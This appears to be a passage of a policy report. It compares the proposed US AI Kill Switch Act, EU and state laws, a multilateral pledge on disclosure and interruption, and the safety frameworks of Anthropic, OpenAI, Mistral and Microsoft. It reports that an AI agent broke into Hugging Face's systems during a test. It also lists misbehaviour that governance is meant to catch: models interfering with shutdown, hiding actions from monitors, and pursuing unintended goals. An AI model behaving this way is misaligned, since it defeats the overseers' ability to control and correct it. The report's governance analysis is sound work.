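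Congress could still override both state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep more protective laws, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

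### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, no law required developers to keep a working ability to intervene when a model misbehaves, as the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

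The duties in U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

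Anthropic and OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. Microsoft probably would too, even if its own models were too small, because it builds OpenAI's models into its products. A company that only put weights online to download might fall outside the definition. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and every year after, so coverage could change quickly.

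A covered company would have to be able to stop a model's inference (the process by which it produces answers), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would write the detailed rules, which could also cover milder steps such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability. It would have to consider requiring companies to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The Paris Call has no counterpart to this idea, which is sensible because a hospital that relies on a model needs a fallback when the company switches it off.

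The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The Secretary could not act merely because a disaster looked likely, but this limit may matter less in practice than it seems to, since several of these incidents could happen well before anyone is hurt.

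After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and logs, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would have to check this, by inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A minor or technical violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days.

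The bill would do little for public disclosure. Companies would report covered incidents to the department within 15 days, but the public would have no right to see the nonpublic information in the reports. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act is also only a proposal. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* describes it as a measure to make developers report safety incidents.

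The bill is also narrower than the interruption pledge. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to that breach. One could argue that the test ends once the model escapes, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would presumably rely on those words.

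In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before a new Congress meets in January. That would be very fast for a bill that has not left committee. If it fails, he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position as the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

The federal government has already indirectly forced an interruption. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

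### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Disclosure | Interruption | Covered developers | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Public reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | None | Any developer of advanced AI that chooses to apply it | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The same, plus a public safety framework | No development or release if risks cannot stay below the company's own thresholds; no shutdown mechanism | Companies that signed, including five of the nine in Paris | Voluntary |
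| Call for Control (September 2026) | Transparent safety protocols, independent evaluation, shared incident reports | None | No company signed | Political appeal by governments |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities and limitations to business customers; serious incidents to regulators | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | Providers on the EU market; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Law; enforceable since August 2026 |
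| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Full model report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Company restricts, withdraws or recalls a model if risk is unacceptable | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act |
| SB 53 (California) | Public framework and summaries of catastrophic risk; confidential reports on internal use | None | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Law since January 2026 |
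| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | None | Large frontier developers | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Confidential incident reports within 15 days | Ability to stop, suspend and shut down; government can order it | Above $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue | Bill in committee |

### Which parts of the pledges were already compulsory

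When Anthropic and OpenAI signed the disclosure pledge, the law already required much of what it covers. California's SB 53 required them to publish summaries of catastrophic risks, and the EU required them to explain capabilities and limitations to business customers and to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The pledge mainly adds disclosure of known risks that fall short of catastrophe. It also arguably covers evidence that emerges between releases, which SB 53 does not clearly require a company to publish unless the company substantially changes the model.

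Mistral is subject mainly to European law, under which the most detailed information goes to regulators. If the Paris pledge is meant for the public, as seems likely, it adds more to Mistral's obligations than to those of its American competitors, because less of what it covers was already compulsory for Mistral. The same is probably true of Cohere. The smallest signatories may have trained no model above the thresholds in either place. If so, they have few legal duties to disclose risks, though the pledge may not apply to them either.

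Almost no existing law required what the interruption pledge promised. In early December 2026, no EU, California or New York law expressly required developers of general-purpose models to have a shutdown mechanism. The Commission can seek a model's withdrawal, which implies that the company can cut off European customers, but this power does not cover training runs or models used only by the company's staff. The pledge is most clearly new in those two cases.

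California's SB 53 can indirectly create a legal duty to stop a model. It requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, which must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If Anthropic or OpenAI has committed in its framework to stop a model under certain conditions, California can penalise the company for failing to do so. The strength of this duty depends on what the companies chose to write.

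## What the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI already promise

OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as the framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. It does not include OpenAI's best-known promise about stopping, which is to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the most dangerous level of ability. That promise is in the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new text. California's attorney general could argue that the two belong together, because OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices. But OpenAI also writes that the older framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, and its lawyers would presumably cite that.

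Anthropic also separates its voluntary commitments from its legal compliance documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is voluntary. For California's SB 53, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, California might have no legal case against it.

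Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, was close to the top threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September, and no replacement seems to have been in force on 9 November, so it makes sense to compare the 2025 text with the Call.

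### Which risks the frameworks cover

Both companies wrote their frameworks for catastrophes. Anthropic's policy concerns the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has thresholds for four situations:

- A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
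- AI systems with access to sensitive assets could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
- AI automates research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

The policy sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the Call singles them out, and none for nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic covers these risks in its compliance framework. For less extreme risks, it refers readers to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

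OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The Frontier Governance Framework adds harmful manipulation, loss of control, and nuclear and radiological weapons, in line with the EU's Code of Practice. It is meant to address severe harm, including catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may handle this risk better than testing beforehand. Most of its levels for loss of control are also exploratory.

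The Call's disclosure pledge has no minimum severity, so it covers risks that neither company's framework does. If a company learns that its model sometimes persuades patients to stop taking their medication, it may well mention this in a system card, but its framework for severe risks would not require it to.

### What the companies disclose, and when

Anthropic promises to publish a risk report, a long document assessing the severe risks of its models, every three to six months. Each report covers all the models available to the public on a chosen date, at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic has to present its test results, describe its safeguards and how well they work, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the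 danger that competitors' models already create.

In the policy, Anthropic mentions that it publishes system cards with new models, but it doesn't formally promise to do so. It does promise a separate risk analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This partly solves the problem of a dangerous model appearing just after a risk report.

Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report for reasons that include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and it states that this list is not complete. Since July it has had to disclose each redaction, so readers can at least see where something is missing. It also aims to justify each redaction briefly.

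Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework promised less. In October 2024, Anthropic summarised its duty as releasing "key information" about its evaluations and deployments, without sensitive details. It added regular risk reports only in the February 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic (2026) presented partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent.

OpenAI ties disclosure mainly to launches. Under the Preparedness Framework, it publishes test results for each tracked risk with major releases, along with its reasons for going ahead. It may summarise or redact this material to protect safety or intellectual property. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, it writes a model report on each covered model and publishes details in a system card "or in other reporting" when the model launches.

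OpenAI promises to reassess a model and update its report if later evidence, such as a major incident, seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. This promise covers only models subject to the EU's AI Act. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It will not consider one necessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The EU requires companies to send these reports to regulators, but OpenAI does not promise in the framework to publish the updates, so the public may not see them.

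On content and timing, the Call asks for much less than Anthropic's policy and somewhat less than OpenAI's. A company could satisfy it with a few clear pages. But the Call has no exception for trade secrets or for models that a company will soon replace. A redaction that hides the existence of a risk is therefore hard to reconcile with the pledge, even if the company's own rules allow it.

### Outside review

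Anthropic must commission a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Any one of four parties can declare that a report is this heavily redacted: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy), the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body outside management that helps oversee the company).

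"Highly capable" has a demanding definition. Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress would have to speed up dramatically, probably because of automated research. Anthropic counts two years of progress in one as dramatic. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a rough measure that combines computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve about 81-fold. Anthropic added in July that automation does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. This makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it also delays compulsory outside review.

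That day may have come already. In November Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Critics were attacking Anthropic at the time for racing towards AI that can build itself, so the part it activated may well be the one on automated research. This is a guess based on a second-hand source and worth checking with Anthropic.

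When a full review happens, its terms are good. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions are reasonable. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like. The trust can also request a review at any time, although that review may stay private.

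Anthropic has also promised to have an outside party check, roughly once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. The Call's promise to support evaluation "where appropriate" is weak, but slightly stronger than that. The Call adds little to Anthropic's written commitments.

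Both companies have recently gone further in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. A week after the signing, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The Call asks for support "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so these schemes could make it harder for either company to later refuse evaluators because it has no such arrangements.

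### Models in training and internal use

Anthropic's risk reports also cover some models that only its staff use. A model qualifies if it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once the company concludes that it is using such a model internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, unless it has already done so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on unreleased models and another on the review before internal use, which suggests that the company takes this part of the policy seriously.

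Anthropic decides for itself whether a model's risks are significantly greater. The rule doesn't cover a model still in training that nobody is using for work yet, or an internal model whose only new danger is greater knowledge of pathogens. Even so, the rule requires more for unreleased models than the Call clearly does.

OpenAI's legal framework is narrower. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models used internally, where the risk is that a model gets around its overseers. This closely follows what SB 53 requires. The Preparedness Framework also covers agents used only inside the company if they are a big step up in ability. But its public disclosures accompany major deployments, so OpenAI could assess an internal agent thoroughly without publishing anything about it. The Paris disclosure pledge goes beyond what OpenAI had promised if it covers unreleased models,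 and falls short of what Anthropic had promised if it doesn't.

### What would make each company stop

Anthropic once promised much more about stopping than it does now. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The promise was still there in May 2025, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which begins with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

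Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This argument has some force, particularly against a long pause in developing new models. It is much weaker against briefly interrupting a misbehaving model, because a company wouldn't fall behind its competitors by switching off one faulty agent for an afternoon. Competition is therefore hardly a reason for Anthropic to lack the means to interrupt its models.

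Version 3.4 still obliges Anthropic to delay development and release in two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make such an argument. Anthropic must then at least match those competitors' overall level of safety.

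These scenarios leave a large gap. Neither applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, which is also the situation that would worry people most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary, so the pause probably owes more to that freedom than to either scenario.

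OpenAI's promise is firmer. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. For Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes this specification itself, so it might never need to halt if it has the specification ready in advance.

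OpenAI has already had to apply these thresholds. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the company's first Critical designation. It also described the stronger safeguards that release would require, so reaching the Critical level evidently did not rule out releasing the model.

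Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI does not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds enough safeguards. The highest of the framework's three tiers for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as the Critical level, so Astra presumably belongs there. Reaching a tier informs a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not by itself stop anything.

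The closest match to the interruption pledge is in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that OpenAI published six weeks before the signing. The guidelines call for written safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use such cases, and OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star".

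Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. OpenAI also wants a ready plan for pausing all affected runs when a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case. The automatic pause is close to what engineers call fail-safe, because the run stops when people fail to react.

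The Call doesn't specify what should trigger an interruption, so it is less demanding on that point than either company's framework. It is more demanding about the ability to interrupt. In its policy, Anthropic doesn't promise to build or maintain a way to shut models down, and it could keep its promises to delay by not starting the next training run. OpenAI's guidelines do describe such a mechanism for training, but OpenAI called the guidelines initial and was still putting them into practice.

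### Who can waive the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and the resulting decisions. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report. The officer also interprets the policy. The policy has no formal waiver, but the company hardly needs one, because it assesses most of the conditions itself. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached an earlier version of the automated-research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

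Anthropic's promise about safeguards is similarly flexible. When it describes a safeguard in a risk report, it promises to keep its practice in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Anthropic could therefore weaken a safeguard, report this in its next risk report and still keep the promise, although it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

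Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The training guidelines are stricter in one respect, because each of the senior leaders who review a safety case, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, can veto the run. Before the review, another staff member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer.

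It is less clear who does the underlying work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The May framework gives the "Head of Preparedness" a role in proposing updates, so it is reasonable to ask OpenAI who holds that post and what staff they have.

The Call is less specific than either company about who decides, but neither of its pledges has a clause about competitors. A signatory cannot excuse a missing shutdown mechanism by pointing out that Google never promised to have one. The Call is considerably stricter here, because both companies now reserve some freedom to respond to careless rivals.

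### How the companies can change their frameworks

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text and a list of the changes by the day it takes effect. Some changes make the company's duties easier to meet. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Its reason, that rushing makes tests worse, is plausible, but a deadline binds a company only loosely if the company can change it after missing it.

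OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework. The company presents important updates to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. A new rule could therefore apply for almost a month before anyone outside the company knows of it. OpenAI reviews the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and changes to it go through the same group and leaders who apply it.

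Both companies plan further changes. OpenAI is working on a framework to turn its training guidelines into settled rules. On 18 November, nine days after the signing, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei hopes to formalise the company's recent voluntary steps.

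No single company can amend the Call, so in this respect it is more demanding than a company's own safety framework. A signatory could still ignore the Call or withdraw from it, but the governments that also signed would see it do so, which is probably more embarrassing than publishing a new version of its own framework.

| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI | The Call, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Catastrophic risks; cyberattacks only in the compliance framework | Severe harm, including cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control | More: no minimum severity |
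| Content and timing of disclosure | Risk report every three to six months, with redactions | System card or similar at launch; limited updates | Less detail and no deadline, but fewer exceptions |
| Outside review | Compulsory for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models | Optional | About the same for Anthropic; slightly more for OpenAI |
| Disclosure on internal models | Yes, if risks are significantly greater than before | No clear public duty | Unclear |
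| Trigger for stopping | Two narrow scenarios that depend on competitors | Critical level without specified safeguards; unanswered alerts in training | Less: no trigger |
| Ability to interrupt | No promise | Guidelines for reinforcement learning | More: all operations within the company's control |
| Waiver | Depends largely on the company's own judgement | Leadership decides; may respond to rivals | More: no exception for competition |
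| Changes | Board, after consulting the trust | Leadership and legal department, with board oversight | More: no company can amend it alone |

### Whether the Call only restates existing practice

It is reasonable to suspect that the companies pledged only what they were already doing. Both regularly published information on capabilities and severe risks. OpenAI had described automatic pauses in training weeks earlier, and Anthropic may well have had similar tools, though its policy makes no commitment about them. The developers also secured a reference to "existing practices and arrangements" in the paragraph that contains the pledges. Engineers at both companies probably had little new to build on 10 November.

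The sceptic is mostly right about disclosure at Anthropic. A company that follows the Responsible Scaling Policy will have disclosed most of what it knows about the most severe risks, in far more detail than the Call requires. The pledge extends disclosure to less severe risks, and to cyberattacks if the company has not covered them elsewhere. It adds somewhat more for OpenAI, mainly by requiring disclosure of evidence found between launches.

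The sceptic's case is much weaker on interruption. Before the signing, Anthropic had a means of stopping an internal model, but its policy did not oblige the company to maintain it. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning, which is only one stage of training, and its Preparedness Framework reserves the strictest rule for Critical models. The Call requires a signatory to be able to shut down every frontier model it runs, including one that has passed all its safety tests and that only a few dozen employees use. This is useful because the tests may be wrong, and a company that builds a shutdown mechanism only for models it considers dangerous will lack one when a supposedly safe model misbehaves.

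The new duty is still limited, because it does not restore Anthropic's old promise to pause and would not have required OpenAI to halt Astra. But if OpenAI dropped the automatic pause from its guidelines, or Anthropic rewrote its policy for a tenth time, both companies would still have to be able to stop their models during training and internal use.

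## What Mistral, Microsoft and the other signatories already promise

In Seoul in May 2024, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, but it does not seem to have done so yet. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, lists twelve developers with such policies. They include Microsoft and Cohere but not Mistral or any of the five smaller companies on the Canadian list of signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the frameworks published since Seoul on 65 criteria, also counted twelve. METR's list refers to versions from 2025, so a newer document could be missing from it, but no Mistral framework seems to have appeared since.

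### The framework Mistral has not published

Mistral may well have a framework that only regulators have seen. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to write a framework and a model report, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Both go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most.

These duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Mistral's flagship, Mistral Large 4, is probably near or above that threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Large 4 has a trillion parameters but only 49 billion are active at a time, so it would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Some developers have trained on that much text, and Mistral's 3,800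 Nvidia chips could probably process it in a month or two.

Even if Mistral filed a framework in Brussels, the public cannot tell how much risk the company accepts, what would make it stop a model, who may grant an exception or how it changes its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least published answers that outsiders can criticise. The Call does not require a public framework, so Mistral isn't breaking it. But Mistral has apparently left a similar voluntary promise unfulfilled for almost two years, which is a good reason to check its new promises closely.

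### What Mistral publishes with a release

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on its own servers on 6 October 2026. On 29 October it put the weights of an improved version on Hugging Face, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Both times Mistral published a long blog post detailing what the model can do. *Introducing Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the preview solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. The preview also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patching it. Several leading closed models scored near zero on that test because they refused the task.

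Mistral presents this skill as an advantage for defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. That is fair, but an attacker also needs to confirm a flaw before exploiting it. The disclosure pledge covers both capabilities and known risks, which are nearly the same in this case.

Mistral's post on the weights, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, usefully discloses a measure of the risk. On average, the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests drawn from three existing test sets, which means it did not refuse about one in thirty. Among the other open models Mistral tested, Kimi K3 came closest with 94%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only 51%.

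However, the refusal rate describes the model as Mistral ships it. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the refusals by abliteration, a risk that developers acknowledge in the Call. If that works, the refusal rate no longer matters much, and the scores on the hacking tests are a better measure of the danger.

Mistral probably knows more about this than the refusal rate shows. During the preview, it arranged for security companies, vetted partners and state authorities to test a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Any dangerous behaviour they reported to Mistral is a known risk under the pledge. Anyone checking whether Mistral keeps its word could start by asking for a summary of the testers' findings.

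*Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, judged that opening the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and faults. Revised tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis were more informative. They supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but showed weaknesses in programming, although Mistral advertises Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding. The pledge also covers limitations, and readers learned about some of Large 4's from outsiders.

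Mistral's technical documentation can be much less detailed than its launch posts. Its page for Medium 3, a model from May 2025, lists features and how much text the model can take in, but has no section on risks. In Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, the company also scores zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. The Call doesn't require developers to disclose that, so the score is only weak evidence of how open Mistral will be about risks.

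### Stopping a model when the weights are public

Mistral signed the Call eleven days after it released the weights of Large 4, its most capable model. By then it could not fully apply the interruption pledge to that model, because nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

Mistral treats this as a selling point. In *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, Ortiz (2026) reports that its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said businesses can build cyber defences on an open-weight model without fearing its sudden withdrawal. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, likewise describes a pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. They have some reason to worry, since American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June. But if Mistral discovers that Large 4 does something dangerous, it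 can only ask the people running their own copies to stop.

The pledge still covers much of what Mistral does. The company trains in its own data centres, so it can stop a training run without asking a cloud provider. It gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview and saw "no signs of saturation", so more such runs seem likely. It also plans to build specialised models on top of Large 4. Mistral also controls the copies it hosts for customers. It operates its European service end to end, but in other regions its control may depend on contracts with whoever runs the servers.

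Switching off the hosted copies would cut off many users, at least for a while, because a trillion-parameter model needs roughly half a terabyte of memory or more, far more than an ordinary computer has. A determined attacker could still run a downloaded copy.

For a company like Mistral, the best time to interrupt a model is before it publishes the weights. For 23 days in October, Mistral could still have withdrawn Large 4 altogether if the testers had found something alarming. But on the first day of the preview, when most of the testing presumably still lay ahead, it announced that the weights would follow by the end of the month, though it could have postponed the release. The Call does not require companies to publish a list of findings that would delay or cancel a release. Such a list would make the pledge mean much more for open-weight models.

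Mistral has other, more limited tools. It marked Medium 3 as deprecated in May 2026 and directs customers to a newer version, but this routine retirement does not show that Mistral could cut off a model within minutes. In August it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks the outputs of other models against rules that developers write in ordinary language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). Shieldstral could help a careful business that runs Large 4 on its own servers, but a criminal running the model would leave it out.

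Mistral's catalogue also lists models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands does not limit the interruption pledge to models a developer built itself. If Mistral runs the Chinese models on its own servers, as the catalogue suggests, it should be able to stop them too.

### Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft, unlike Mistral, has a public framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is the February 2026 revision of a text from a year earlier. It covers five dangerous abilities:

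- helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping with highly disruptive cyberattacks
- completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research
- undermining human control
- manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour at scale

Microsoft rates models from low to critical on the first three risks. It is still working out how to test for the other two and how much of each to accept.

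Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with general tests of reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs these tests during and after training, before release, and at least every six months. Only models that do well go on to specific tests for dangerous abilities. This saves effort, but it might miss a model that has mediocre general scores and is unusually good at, say, writing malware. Microsoft seems aware of the problem, since it intends to move towards screening for dangerous abilities directly.

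Microsoft promises to publish a model's capabilities, limitations, relevant test results and risk rating. It sets no deadline, and it will withhold commercially sensitive information, though the disclosure pledge makes no such exception. It also promises to give customers who build on a model documentation on lesser risks that remain, such as bias. This brings Microsoft's commitments closer to the pledge than a framework that covers only catastrophic risks.

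Outside testers are less certain to get access. Depending on the model's risk, Microsoft may give them access to the model or only have them review Microsoft's own tests. Staff independent of the development team decide whether to involve them. The Call's own wording on evaluators is about as flexible.

Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until its safeguards are sufficient. It can release a model only if the model's risk is rated low or medium after safeguards. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, Microsoft's has no exception for cases where competitors are careless. But Microsoft may consider how much a model adds to the danger from existing tools, including open-weight models. A release like Mistral Large 4 could therefore lower the risk rating of a Microsoft model with similar hacking skills.

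The rule may be hardest to apply to autonomy. Microsoft rates a model as high-risk if it can do several days' worth of general work alone, or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level. Training a model to refuse can keep it from helping with a nerve agent, but customers want a model that codes by itself, and it is not obvious what safeguard would lower that model's rating to medium. Microsoft might have to pause the product or interpret its own rule generously.

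At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. The company's framework has no formal waiver. Microsoft discusses possible changes to the framework at least once a year, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews them. The company publishes important changes within 30 days of adopting them. Employees can report concerns anonymously.

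The framework has no separate rules for internal use. Screening starts during training, so it covers unreleased models, but the formal approval concerns deployment. Microsoft also does not promise to build or maintain an interruption mechanism, a commitment that the interruption pledge adds. It does define loss of control partly as a model that people can no longer reliably shut down, and it has procedures for responding to incidents.

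Training a model to accept shutdown would not be enough to keep that pledge, because the pledge concerns the developer's means of stopping the model. Such training can make shutdown easier, but the developer also needs a mechanism that works even if the model resists.

### Models that Microsoft hosts for others

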